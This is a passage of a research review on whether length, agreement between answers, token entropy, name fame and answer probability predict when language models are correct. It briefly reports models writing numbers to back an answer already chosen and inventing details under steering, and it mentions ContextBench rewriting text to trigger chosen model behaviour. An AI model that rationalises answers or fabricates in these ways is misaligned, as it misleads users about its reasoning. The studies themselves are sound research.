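Devic and colleagues conclude that length becomes a useful cue only after a model has been trained to reason. Althoubi (2026) disagrees in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Across eight models, the AUROC of length on the MATH-500 competition problems ranged from 0.838 to 0.929, and the highest figure came from Google's Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training. Althoubi attributes the difference between the two papers' results to answer format. On mathematics problems with open answers, from MATH-500 and two contests, AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965. On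 multiple-choice questions it ranged from 0.521 to 0.798, which is close to what Devic and colleagues found. A model without reasoning training writes about the same amount for every multiple-choice question, but any model writes more for a hard mathematics problem.

Lucky guesses also hold down the multiple-choice figures. Suppose a model with accuracy a knows the answers to a share K of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance c of guessing right. Then K = (a − c)/(1 − c). Even a perfect cue can only place a lucky guess above an unlucky one half the time, so the highest possible AUROC is

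K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a

Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of the four-option GPQA-Diamond science questions right. By this formula, it could answer only 18% of the questions without guessing, and more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. No cue taken from its own output could therefore score above 0.735. More accurate models have a higher ceiling, around 0.9 for most of the others Althoubi tested, so guessing explains only part of the gap between formats.

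Length is also confounded with other cues. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500 gave an AUROC of 0.807, but this fell to 0.474 when Althoubi removed the effect of length, because longer texts contain more of these words. *U-Space* (2026) tested the effect of length by inserting extra reasoning while keeping the question and answer fixed. Some uncertainty scores rose and others fell, depending on how they combined the tokens. *U-Space* also found that models differ in their typical lengths, so pooling several models can make a wordy one look unsure.

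All these AUROCs compare answers to different questions, and hard questions produce both longer reasoning and more errors. To check whether length is only a sign of difficulty, Devic and colleagues sorted 10,000 mathematics questions by GPT-4o's difficulty ratings and found that length still predicted correctness better than chance within each level. However, a question that GPT-4o rates as easy may be hard for another model. Comparing repeated answers to the same question is a better test because the question's difficulty stays the same.

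### Comparing answers to the same question

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, drew 20 answers to each question from four models. They then scored the answer with the shortest reasoning, the one with the longest, and one picked at random. The mathematics questions came from the AIME of 2024 and 2025 and from HMMT, a university-run tournament for school students. The table gives the percentage correct:

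| Model | Maths: shortest | Maths: random | Maths: longest | GPQA: shortest | GPQA: random | GPQA: longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 | 69.1 | 65.1 | 57.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 | 64.7 | 63.7 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 (670B) | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 63.1 |

Length therefore helps predict whether an answer is correct even when difficulty is constant. Unusually long reasoning is stronger evidence of a wrong answer than unusually short reasoning is of a right one. In mathematics, choosing the longest answer lowered every model's score by at least 12 points, while choosing the shortest raised the scores of three of the four models by about 5 points or less. There were only 90 mathematics problems, so QwQ's gain of 2.2 points amounts to two problems.

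Length also becomes a weaker sign of correctness as questions get harder. Hassid and colleagues split the questions into thirds by how often each model answered them correctly. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in mathematics, correct answers averaged 4,900 tokens and wrong ones 13,700 in the easiest third. In the hardest third, the averages were 14,400 and 15,800. On the hardest third of GPQA, correct answers were as long as wrong ones or slightly longer in all four models. Token entropy had a similar weakness on MATH500, where it was a better sign of occasional slips than of errors on problems too hard for the model.

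A single cut-off for length is risky because correct answers to hard mathematics problems were, on average, longer than wrong answers to easy ones. A rule that rejected every answer over 14,000 tokens would discard many correct answers to hard problems.

Other studies mostly agree that wrong answers tend to be longer. *ShorterBetter* (2025) examined mathematics problems that two small DeepSeek models solved only some of the time, and found that wrong answers averaged over 5,000 tokens more than correct answers to the same problem. *OpenThoughts* (2025) found that choosing the shortest answer was more accurate than choosing the longest for most models on the 2024 AIME, but that choosing the most common answer was generally better than either.

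The relationship between length and accuracy may not be a straight line, though. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) ranked ten answers to each question by length and found that very short answers were also less accurate, because they often left out necessary reasoning. Fluency validity depends only on which of two answers is shorter, so it would understate how well length predicts correctness if moderately short answers are the most accurate.

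Longer reasoning can also accompany better answers. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), models read a document and listed which things in it caused which others. Most did slightly better when they reasoned for longer. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.50 in the quarter of cases with the shortest reasoning to 0.58 in the quarter with the longest. The correlations were small, and statistically significant for only two models. Perhaps thoroughness helps more when a task asks for a complete list than when a question has one answer.

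People and models tend to take longest on the same problems, but they differ in how long their failed attempts last. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed data from the de Varda study and its sources. On the grid puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle, while for the models, failed attempts lasted longer. People often fail quickly because they give up, whereas a model that has gone wrong tends to keep writing. A short human response time can therefore mean either that the problem was easy or that the person made little effort.

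Wang had only one answer per model for each puzzle, so the comparison is between different models on the same puzzle. A weak model that also writes long answers would produce the same pattern. On a third task, relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer than failed ones in one version of the analysis, but each model made only five to eight errors.

### How to measure agreement

With numbers or multiple-choice letters, an evaluator can measure agreement simply by counting matching replies. With ordinary sentences, two replies can use different words for the same fact. Semantic entropy deals with this. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues described it in 2023, and Sebastian Farquhar, Kuhn and two co-authors applied it to detecting false answers in *Nature* in 2024. It has three steps:

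1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.
2. Group the replies by meaning. Two replies belong together if each implies the other, which a separate language model judges.
3. Compute the entropy as for tokens, with each group's share of the replies in place of a token's probability.

Suppose that a model is asked ten times when the Suez Canal opened, and seven replies give 1869 in different wordings, two give 1859 and one gives 1867. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 1.16 bits. If all three wrong replies had given 1859, the entropy would have been 0.88 bits. Semantic entropy therefore depends on how the minority replies are spread, while a count of the most common answer does not. If all ten replies agree, the entropy is zero whether they are right or wrong.

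Agreement between answers predicted correctness well in Althoubi's tests, which drew eight answers to each problem. The answers were easy to group because they were numbers or letters. Entropy over the eight answers had an average AUROC of 0.828 to 0.879, depending on the model. Entropy at the answer tokens was far less stable, and its AUROC within a single model ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 across the five benchmarks.

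Unanimous errors are the main weakness of using agreement to detect errors. Althoubi describes a 2025 study by Hexiang Tan and colleagues, who drew 15 replies per question and separated unanimous errors, where all the replies agreed, from mixed ones. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on the mixed errors and 0.46 on the unanimous ones. The second figure is low almost by definition, because unanimous errors have an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. Correct answers can at best tie with them, so AUROC can't exceed 0.5. How often unanimous errors occur is therefore more important than how well the score detects them.

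### What reasoning does to agreement

Reasoning could plausibly make unanimous errors more or less common. Althoubi tested this by switching the reasoning stage of two Qwen3 models on and off. The measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical:

C = Σ m(m − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers to a problem, and m is the number of those that give a particular wrong answer. If three of four wrong answers are 12 and the fourth is 15, C is 6/12, or 0.5.

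| | Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | Qwen3-32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons, which also included the AMC contest, though the results for single benchmarks are uncertain because reasoning leaves few errors to count. A model that reasons makes fewer mistakes but is more likely to repeat the ones it makes, which weakens the argument that false answers scatter.

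Reasoning modestly weakened agreement as a cue. For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four benchmarks combined. The declines were similar or smaller for the larger model. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37% to 14%, so the overall benefit to users was large.

A cue with a high AUROC doesn't necessarily help to choose between answers to the same question. Althoubi took a vote among the eight answers and gave more weight to those that scored well on a confidence cue, such as length. The weighted vote was not significantly better than an equal vote in any of 280 combinations of method, benchmark and model, and it hardly ever changed the result. Hassid and colleagues instead discarded all but the first three answers to finish. In mathematics, a vote among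 those three consistently beat a vote among all the answers. Althoubi didn't test discarding, so the two results are compatible.

### "The Alignment Tax"

The evidence so far comes largely from mathematics and examinations. *The Alignment Tax*, by Mingyi Liu, tests token entropy and response length on mathematics and factual questions, but tests agreement between answers only on the factual questions. It mainly uses Qwen3-14B. The mathematics problems come from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and the factual questions come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception.

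Liu tested Qwen3-14B on 500 GSM8K problems, and it answered 84.4% correctly. Token entropy predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.706 when averaged over the answer and 0.724 when measured at its highest value. Response length did better, at 0.849, and adding entropy to it raised the AUROC by only 0.002. Keeping only the half of the answers with the lowest entropy raised accuracy to 93.2%, and keeping only the shortest half raised it to 96.0%. The paper is inconsistent about whether wrong answers were longer or shorter, but its note on the results associates longer answers with failed steps, which agrees with the other studies of mathematics.

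On the 790 TruthfulQA questions, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.52, and length was also close to chance. When another language model judged correctness, the AUROC for entropy rose to 0.599. That judge was small and agreed with the benchmark's reference answers 77% of the time. Errors in the labels tend to pull any AUROC toward 0.5, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.

The overall result also hides differences between topics. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.658 in twelve categories, including health and advertising, and 0.395 in twelve others. It looks as if entropy works as expected in some domains and in reverse in others. But each category had only about 14 questions, and Liu concedes that choosing the groups after the fact may have exaggerated the contrast.

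Length can be useful for factual questions, since it reached 0.810 on TriviaQA for OpenThinker2. That model reasons at length before it answers, whereas Liu's factual answers were short. TruthfulQA also targets false beliefs that a model may have learned thoroughly, so there is little reason to expect a longer answer when the model repeats one.

Liu drew ten replies to each TruthfulQA question and found that on 40% of the questions all ten fell into one group. On those questions, semantic entropy is zero, so it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, while token entropy still had an AUROC of 0.603. On a 200-question subset, the share of questions for which Qwen3-14B gave ten matching replies rose from 1% before post-training to 28.5% afterwards.

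The size of the effect depends on how the model is trained. Liu followed two other models through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and then through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable than rejected ones. In Zephyr, the share of questions with a single group rose from 0% before fine-tuning to 1.5% after it and 4.0% after DPO. In Tulu 3, it stayed at 0% after fine-tuning and reached only 0.5% after the last stage, which also included reinforcement learning. Mean token entropy in the Zephyr series fell from 1.175 to 0.776 nats, so model fluency rose as the replies became more alike.

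There is good evidence that post-training makes replies more alike, but the 40% figure depends heavily on how replies are grouped and how long they can be. Liu grouped replies by their shared letter pairs. Mistral-7B's replies formed a single group on 1% of questions by this method, but on 78% of a 50-question subset when they were grouped by numerical representations of their meaning. Qwen3-14B's share of questions with a single group fell from 32% to 8% on 50 questions when the limit on its replies rose from 40 to 200 tokens.

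The explanation is also incomplete, because identical replies can't account for the failure on most questions. When Liu grouped Qwen3-14B's replies by mutual implication, as semantic entropy normally does, only 6% to 9% of questions had a single group, yet the AUROC was still just 0.50 to 0.51. Liu notes that this method often put paraphrases of the same answer into different groups, which would make the replies look more varied than they were. The study doesn't report the AUROC of agreement before post-training, so it shows that training reduces variety but doesn't directly show that this made agreement a worse cue.

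### Which measure to use in which domain

The studies used different models and methods, so only large differences between these AUROCs mean much:

| Domain | Length | Agreement | Token probability or entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.76–0.97 | 0.92–0.96 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.85 | No figure | 0.71–0.72 |
| Multiple-choice examinations | 0.52–0.80 | 0.61–0.80 | 0.44–0.83 |
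| General knowledge | 0.75–0.81 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.77–0.84 |
| Popular misconceptions | Near 0.5 | 0.45–0.59 | 0.52–0.60 |

For math problems with open answers, the length of the reasoning is a strong cue to correctness and takes no extra computation. Agreement between answers is at least as good a cue but takes several times the computation. None of the three measures helps much with popular misconceptions, as expected when a model has learned the wrong answer well. Results on multiple-choice questions vary so much that an evaluator needs to test the measures on the particular model and subject.

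The evidence on general knowledge is more limited than it looks in the table. Liu quotes the agreement figures from the developers of SINdex, a refinement of semantic entropy, who tested older Llama 2 and Mistral models. The same method scored 0.451 on TruthfulQA with a newer model, but the drop could come from the questions, the model or both. The length figures come from one reasoning model.

Most studies of repeated answers to the same question used mathematics or science questions, so it is unclear whether the shorter of two answers about history or law is more likely to be right. The models tested were mostly open-weight ones from 2025. *SELFDOUBT* describes length as inconsistent across models, and a length cut-off that works for one model may fail for its successor.

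## Controlled tests: changing fame, order or wording while the truth stays fixed

Benchmark results can show that a model's more fluent answers are more often correct, but not why. Suppose a model answers quickly, and with high probability, that the Nile is longer than the Danube. It may have learned both lengths, or only that "Nile" is a common name in text about long rivers. Either would produce the same correlation on a benchmark, because models tend to know most about famous things. But when the more famous river is the shorter one, a model that relies on fame will be wrong, while one that compares lengths will still be right.

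To separate a cue such as familiarity from the truth, researchers have to vary the cue independently. Hertwig and colleagues did this by using a syllable task to make some city names more familiar, regardless of the cities' populations.

### Rivers, cities and chemical elements

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked language models questions much like those in the human experiments, such as which of two rivers is longer. They took the true values from Wikidata, a public database, for ten quantities, from the height of buildings to the heat of chilli peppers. For each quantity they used up to 1,000 of the most famous items, measured by page views. They paired every item with one from the upper half of the ranking and one from the lower half, which gave a mix of close and easy comparisons.

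Ten open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters answered twelve versions of each question. The researchers used six wordings, three to ask for the larger item and three for the smaller, and presented each wording with the names in both orders. The 196 countries produced 196 × 2 × 12 = 4,704 questions. The researchers also asked each model for the actual numbers, such as the length of the Danube in kilometres.

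Every model's numbers ranked the pairs more accurately than its direct choices did. The models' choices often contradicted figures they could state, and they would have made fewer mistakes by comparing those figures. The smallest models' choices were barely better than chance. Larger models chose better, but not always because they knew more. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave numbers that ranked pairs more accurately than some much larger models' numbers did, but these two models made worse choices. An evaluator who saw only the choices would have concluded that they didn't know the facts.

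Models were also generally less accurate when the question asked for the smaller item rather than the larger, even though the same two numbers determine the answer either way. The gap shrank as models got larger and was negligible for Qwen3-32B.

### How the balanced subset works

Lehmann and colleagues suspected that three surface cues were influencing the choices:

- fame, or which item has more page views
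- order, or which name comes first in the question
- word association, or how much closer a name is to words such as "longest" than to words such as "shortest", in a numerical map of which words occur in similar contexts

In ordinary data, cues such as fame and word association overlap with each other and with learned facts. Mount Everest is famous because it is the highest mountain, its name often appears near "tallest", and models have learned its height. A correct answer about Everest could come from any of the three.

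The researchers therefore labelled every comparison by whether each of the three cues, and the model's own numbers, favoured the right answer. These four yes-or-no labels give 16 combinations. For each wording, the researchers drew as many cases from each combination as the rarest one had. If the rarest combination has 20 cases, the balanced subset has 320. Fame favours the right answer in 160 of them, and the model's numbers are right in 80 of those 160. Each cue is right half the time, and whether it is right doesn't predict whether another cue or the model's numbers are right.

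Balancing discards a lot of data. Only 90 of Qwen3-32B's 4,704 country comparisons remained, presumably because the model's population figures rarely gave the wrong order. The results for single quantities are therefore less reliable than those for all ten together.

The effect of each cue is a risk ratio:

risk ratio = accuracy when the cue favours the right answer / accuracy when it favours the wrong answer

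A ratio of 1 means that the cue makes no difference.

| Cue | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Order of the names | Nearly 2 for Qwen3-1.7B, and the strongest surface cue in every model |
| Fame | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Word association | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| The model's own numbers | About 1.5 for the largest models |

The effect of fame is modest but consistent. Suppose a model has a risk ratio of 1.2 and is right 50% of the time when fame favours the wrong item. It is then right 60% of the time when fame favours the right item. Each case makes up half of the subset, so the model picks the more famous item as the larger one in ½ × 0.60 + ½ × 0.50 = 55% of pairs.

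In most of the small and medium-sized models, the order of the names had a larger effect than the models' own numbers. Order is also the cue most clearly unrelated to the truth, because the researchers could reverse the names without changing anything else.

Fame is harder to isolate because the researchers couldn't make a river more famous. Instead, they selected pairs in which the more famous river was the shorter one. Such pairs may differ in other ways that nobody measured. The researchers estimate that a hidden factor could account for the effects of fame and word association if it were only modestly associated with both the cue and accuracy (risk ratios of roughly 1.1 to 1.6).

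Risk ratios also depend on a model's starting rate. A gain of ten percentage points gives a ratio of 1.2 for a model that starts at 50%, but 1.125 for one that starts at 80%. Lehmann and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the ratios of different models. This warning also applies to their remark that knowledge becomes more important as models grow.

Better evidence for that remark comes from their comparison of choices that followed the model's numbers with choices that followed surface cues instead. In models with 32 billion parameters, the gap between the two numbers was about 0.79 standard deviations larger when the choice followed the numbers. In models with one billion, the difference was only 0.04. The larger models also relied on surface cues more often when their numbers were inaccurate. They therefore used fame and order mainly when they had little other useful information,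 much as people seem to rely on recognition speed when they know nothing else about two cities.

### How often fame points the right way

The balanced subset can show that a model uses fame, but not whether fame is a valid cue. In that subset, fame is right half the time because the researchers arranged it that way. In Brunswik's terms, the experiment measures cue utilisation. Ecological validity has to come from data in their natural proportions, which Lehmann and colleagues report in an appendix. These are the shares of pairs in which each cue favours the item with the higher value:

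| Quantity | Fame | Word association |
|---|---|---|
| Population of countries | 68% | 68% |
| Capacity of stadiums | 65% | 51% |
| Population of cities | 63% | 61% |
| Length of rivers | 61% | 54% |
| Heat of chilli peppers | 61% | 58% |
| Students at universities | 61% | 55% |
| Social media followers | 58% | 52% |
| Height of mountains | 56% | 52% |
| Height of buildings | 50% | 55% |
| Atomic number of elements | 24% | 50% |

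The fame column shows the strength of the link from criterion to mediator, which Hertwig and colleagues measured with newspaper mentions. Page views only approximate how often a name appears in a model's training text. As in the human experiments, limiting the lists to well-known items may have weakened the links.

For chemical elements, the link is reversed. Hydrogen, carbon and oxygen are famous and have low atomic numbers, whereas most heavy elements are obscure. A building's fame is unrelated to its height, perhaps because people also look up buildings, such as the 33-metre Red Fort in Delhi, for their age or beauty.

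The same habit can therefore help in one domain and do harm in another. Take the model that is right 60% of the time when fame helps and 50% when it misleads. If it used fame equally in every domain, its accuracy would be

- countries: 0.68 × 0.60 + 0.32 × 0.50 = 57%
- buildings: 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 55%
- elements: 0.24 × 0.60 + 0.76 × 0.50 = 52%

The reversal for elements may do little harm, because atomic numbers were the figures the models got right most often, and a misleading cue does the most harm when a model has no better information.

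The reversal complicates another of the study's results. Lehmann and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that predicted each language model's choices from the surface cues alone. For the smallest language models, it predicted the choices better than their own numbers did. But a cue that correlates with the truth, in either direction, will also predict the choices of a model that answers correctly without using the cue. The less famous element has the higher atomic number in 76% of pairs, so a rule that always picked it would agree with a flawless model 76% of the time. For the three largest language models, the surface cues predicted 74% to 75% of choices about elements, which is what we would expect if those models answered correctly without using the cues. Only the balanced subset can separate this explanation from reliance on the cues.

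The study didn't measure token probabilities or answer ease, so the shares in the table are not fluency validities. If a model found the more famous name more fluent in 65% of pairs, both when that name was the correct answer and when it wasn't, fluency validity would be about 0.55 for countries and 0.42 for elements.

### Reasoning before the choice

Lehmann and colleagues repeated the test on three Qwen3 models with thinking switched on. Accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and agreement between the models' choices and their own numbers rose by nearly as much. The effects of fame, order and word association became negligible in the two larger models, but in the smallest, order remained decisive and the other two cues had about as much influence as before.

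Agreement was still far from perfect, partly because a model may give different numbers when it reasons than when it is asked directly. When asked directly, Qwen3-32B put Mount Davis in the eastern United States at 2,160 metres and the Grand Colombier in France at 1,686. When asked which was lower, it wrote in its reasoning that they were about 1,482 and 1,547 metres high, and correctly chose Mount Davis. The real heights are 979 and 1,534 metres. In other cases, the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then write down numbers that supported it, so longer reasoning doesn't guarantee that the answer is based on the stated facts.

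### Recognising a name and knowing the fact

Famous names may influence answers because models have an internal signal of whether they recognise a name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) looked for such signals with sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into patterns, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. It reports patterns that indicate whether the model can recall facts about a particular person or thing, such as an athlete or a film.

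The researchers then changed these patterns while the model was answering, a technique called steering. They could make the model refuse questions it could otherwise answer correctly, or invent details in response to questions it couldn't answer correctly and would otherwise have declined. The name and the facts stayed the same in each case, so the patterns affected whether the model answered.

This resembles the recognition heuristic, except that recognition here affects whether to answer rather than which of two items to choose. The risk is similar, because a model can recognise a name without knowing the fact being asked about. Chatbots may have invented titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation because they recognised him as a computer scientist but had never learned the title. This is a guess, since steering shows that the signal can cause an invented answer but not how many ordinary errors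 it causes.

The patterns came from a base model, but they also controlled refusals in the chat version. *Do I Know This Entity?* suggests that post-training reused an existing mechanism. If so, whether a chatbot answers depends partly on familiarity it acquired from its training text, where fame may or may not correlate with truth.

### Likely and unlikely answers to the same task

Besides varying the fame of the things in a question, researchers can vary how probable the right answer is as a piece of text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) did this with tasks that have exactly one correct answer, such as decoding a shift cipher, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The best-known version, rot-13, moves letters 13 places, so "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!".

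The researchers started with 100 ordinary sentences from a news site. They made less likely versions by replacing some of the words, and very unlikely ones by shuffling the result. The procedure for decoding is the same for all of them. These were GPT-4's results at the two extremes, with the acronym task using common and rare words instead of sentences:

| Task | Accuracy, likely answer | Accuracy, unlikely answer |
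|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Decode Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

GPT-4 is an old model, and these figures don't show what current models can do. But they are still some of the clearest evidence that an answer's probability can affect whether a model gives it, even when that probability has nothing to do with whether the answer is right.

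McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' theorem. The most probable decoding is the sentence with the highest value of

p(coded text | sentence) × p(sentence)

The first term reflects the cipher, and the second reflects how common the sentence is. The second term makes no difference if the model applies the cipher perfectly, because the first term is then zero for every sentence except the right one. Otherwise, several sentences remain possible, and the second term favors the more common ones.

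One of their test sentences was "Well, if they don't code, so be it", an altered version of a sentence with "come" in place of "code". In rot-13, "code" becomes "pbqr" and "come" becomes "pbzr". Suppose a model's grasp of the cipher gives "pbqr" a probability of 0.8 if the word is "code" and 0.1 if it is "come", and that "come" is 100 times as likely in that sentence. The two products are then in the ratio 0.8 to 10, so the model puts 93% on "come". (These probabilities are invented, and the argument doesn't require that a model literally carries out the calculation.)

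When a sentence had one altered word, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both gave the more likely original more often than the correct, altered version. GPT-4 changed "a bridge of their owl" to "own", and "collaborate with otters" to "others". With an uncommon cipher such as rot-10, GPT-4's answers were sometimes almost unrelated to the coded text. One was the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

On such altered sentences, the wrong answer reads better than the right one, so fluency is misleading. If an evaluator compared two decodings of the same message, one with "otters" and one with "others", the smoother one would be wrong. As with popular misconceptions, a good score over a mixed set of messages could hide this reversal, since GPT-4 did best on ordinary sentences.

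Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences correctly with a shift of one letter and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two, which is no harder to carry out but much rarer in internet text. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 to the two GPT models and found that probability affected them too.

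### What reasoning models do on these tasks

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did much better but still had more trouble with unlikely answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely, so in this test longer reasoning was a useful warning that the answer might be wrong.

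Length did not always indicate accuracy, because an uncommon task can take a model more tokens without making its answer less reliable. The model needed far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, but it was almost always right on both (99.9% and 100%).

Later models have largely overcome the problem of uncommon ciphers. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested shifts of 1 to 25 letters on single words. When simply asked to reason step by step, GPT-4o got 79.5% right, and o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting got 98.4%. When the prompt told o3-mini to identify a strategy first, its score fell to 24.6%, mainly because it no longer gave its answers in the required format. A change of wording can therefore lower a model's score without reducing its ability to solve the task.

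That test used only likely words, so it doesn't show whether unlikely answers still cause more errors. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on the leading models of 2026, which may decode both types of sentence almost perfectly. If so, a new test would need harder tasks.

Reasoning models may consider how plausible an answer sounds even when the task doesn't call for it. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes a trial in which DeepSeek-R1 decoded a message correctly but repeatedly questioned the result because it didn't make sense in English. This is only one example, but it shows how expecting fluent text could lead a model to reject a correct answer.

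Whether reasoning reduces the advantage of plausible text also depends on the model. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested sentences with clauses nested inside one another, describing either plausible or implausible events. On hard questions about very complex sentences, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 18.0% to 58.8% for plausible sentences and from 15.6% to 60.8% for implausible ones. This removed Claude's small advantage on plausible sentences, but Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on plausible sentences than on implausible ones.

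### Do fluent questions get better answers?

Tests can also vary the wording of the question. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to encode likely and unlikely sentences in rot-13, so the answer was gibberish either way. Accuracy was 21% for likely sentences and 11% for unlikely ones. GPT-3.5's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. Across their tasks, the probability of the question affected accuracy less than the probability of the answer.

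In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used more realistic prompts. They took Chinese speakers' requests to chatbots for help with writing and had a model translate them into English of varying quality. The model's instructions set separate levels, from 1 to 4, for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (mainly spelling and punctuation). They gave 5,000 of the translated prompts to 34 open-weight models, and another model rated the replies on a five-point scale.

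When a single aspect of the prompt was one level higher, the quality of the reply was 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. For comparison, a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher. Spelling and grammar mistakes in the prompts rarely reappeared in the replies, but prompts with weaker content, organisation or vocabulary tended to get replies with the same weaknesses.

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens conclude that fluent prompts lead to better replies, but their definition of fluency includes content, meaning how relevant and well developed the ideas are. A prompt with more developed ideas may give the model more information about what the user wants. Content and mechanics were the two aspects with the largest effects, and mechanics is closer to fluency in the ordinary sense.

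The researchers also compared prompts with similar meanings. Prompts with better content, vocabulary and mechanics still got better replies, but organisation made almost no difference, and prompts with better grammar got slightly worse replies. If ease of reading were the cause, better grammar should have helped, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of fluency, although it suggests some features of careful writing are useful.

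It doesn't measure correctness either, because its section on "response correctness" reports ratings of overall quality for tasks such as fiction, personal letters and summaries, many of which have no single right answer. The ratings also correlated only moderately with those of human judges (0.55). A more direct test would use questions with known answers, each worded in both fluent and clumsy English with the same information. That would show only whether fluent questions improve accuracy, and an evaluator would still need to check separately whether the more fluent answers are the correct ones.

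## Studies of human and AI readers: does text that reads well tend to be correct?

Most people who use a chatbot never see its token probabilities, so the only fluency they can use as a cue is that of the prose. Studies can test whether readers believe fluent text more (cue utilisation, in Brunswik's terms) and whether fluent text is more often correct (ecological validity). Research on readers mostly measures belief.

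To measure how fluency affects belief, researchers have to show people the same claim in smooth and clumsy wording. To find out whether fluent text is more often correct, they instead need a sample of ordinary text, scored separately for fluency and factual accuracy.

### Do token probabilities match human ratings of fluency?

An evaluator with thousands of answers can't pay people to rate the prose of each one, and would prefer to use a model's probabilities. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) ran a small test of whether those probabilities can replace human ratings. They were developing ways to rewrite a passage so that it triggers a chosen behaviour in a language model but still reads naturally. They measured fluency by cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over a text's tokens, where p is each token's probability. Predictable text has low cross-entropy, whether a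 person or a model wrote it.

Five people rated 80 sentences from short stories, 20 from each of four rewriting methods, on a scale from 0 (completely unnatural) to 5 (perfectly natural). Average ratings tended to be higher when cross-entropy was lower (rank correlation 0.94).

The correlation is probably this high because the sentences varied so much. Some of the paper's rewritten sentences are ordinary English, such as "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear." Others are close to gibberish, such as "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." Almost any measure would rank the first above the second. A modern chatbot's answers would nearly all score close to 5, and this restricted range would probably make the correlation much weaker. Graham and colleagues cite earlier work in which most automatic measures of this type agreed poorly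 with human judgment.

Cross-entropy also fails at low values, because a repeated word is highly predictable but doesn't read well. The researchers therefore reported their main results only for text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range based on human writing. A value of 3 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 5%. A chatbot's own prose usually scores far below 3 when the same model measures it, so the range they considered natural may exclude much of the text an evaluator would want to test. The measure also depends on which model supplies the probabilities.

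The raters judged text fluency. Nobody timed their reading or asked how easy it was, so the test didn't measure felt fluency. The five raters' average score was very reliable (0.95), but the standard conversion for a single rater gives 0.95 / (5 − 4 × 0.95) = 0.79, so one reader's impression would match the probabilities less well. This small test supports using cross-entropy to separate broken sentences from sound ones, but doesn't show that it can rank the sound ones.

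### Fluent text, true and false

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, tested whether people can tell true text from false when both are well written. They argue that readers learned to trust polished prose when it took effort to write, and still trust it now that AI can produce it easily. They prepared a true and a false summary on each of three topics: silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. The false summaries contained inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty" but were written to match the true ones in length, tone and scholarly style.

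Each of 81 participants read three summaries, one on each topic, and rated them from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). One summary had no label, one had a "Made with AI" banner, and one had a panel showing how many of its claims had been verified. Participants gave the unlabelled summaries an average rating of 6.28 when the text was false and 5.78 when it was true, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.43).

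A p-value of 0.43 is too weak a result to settle whether readers can distinguish fluent falsehoods from fluent truths. A difference at least this large would be common if readers had no such ability, but also if they had a modest ability and the sample was too small to detect it.

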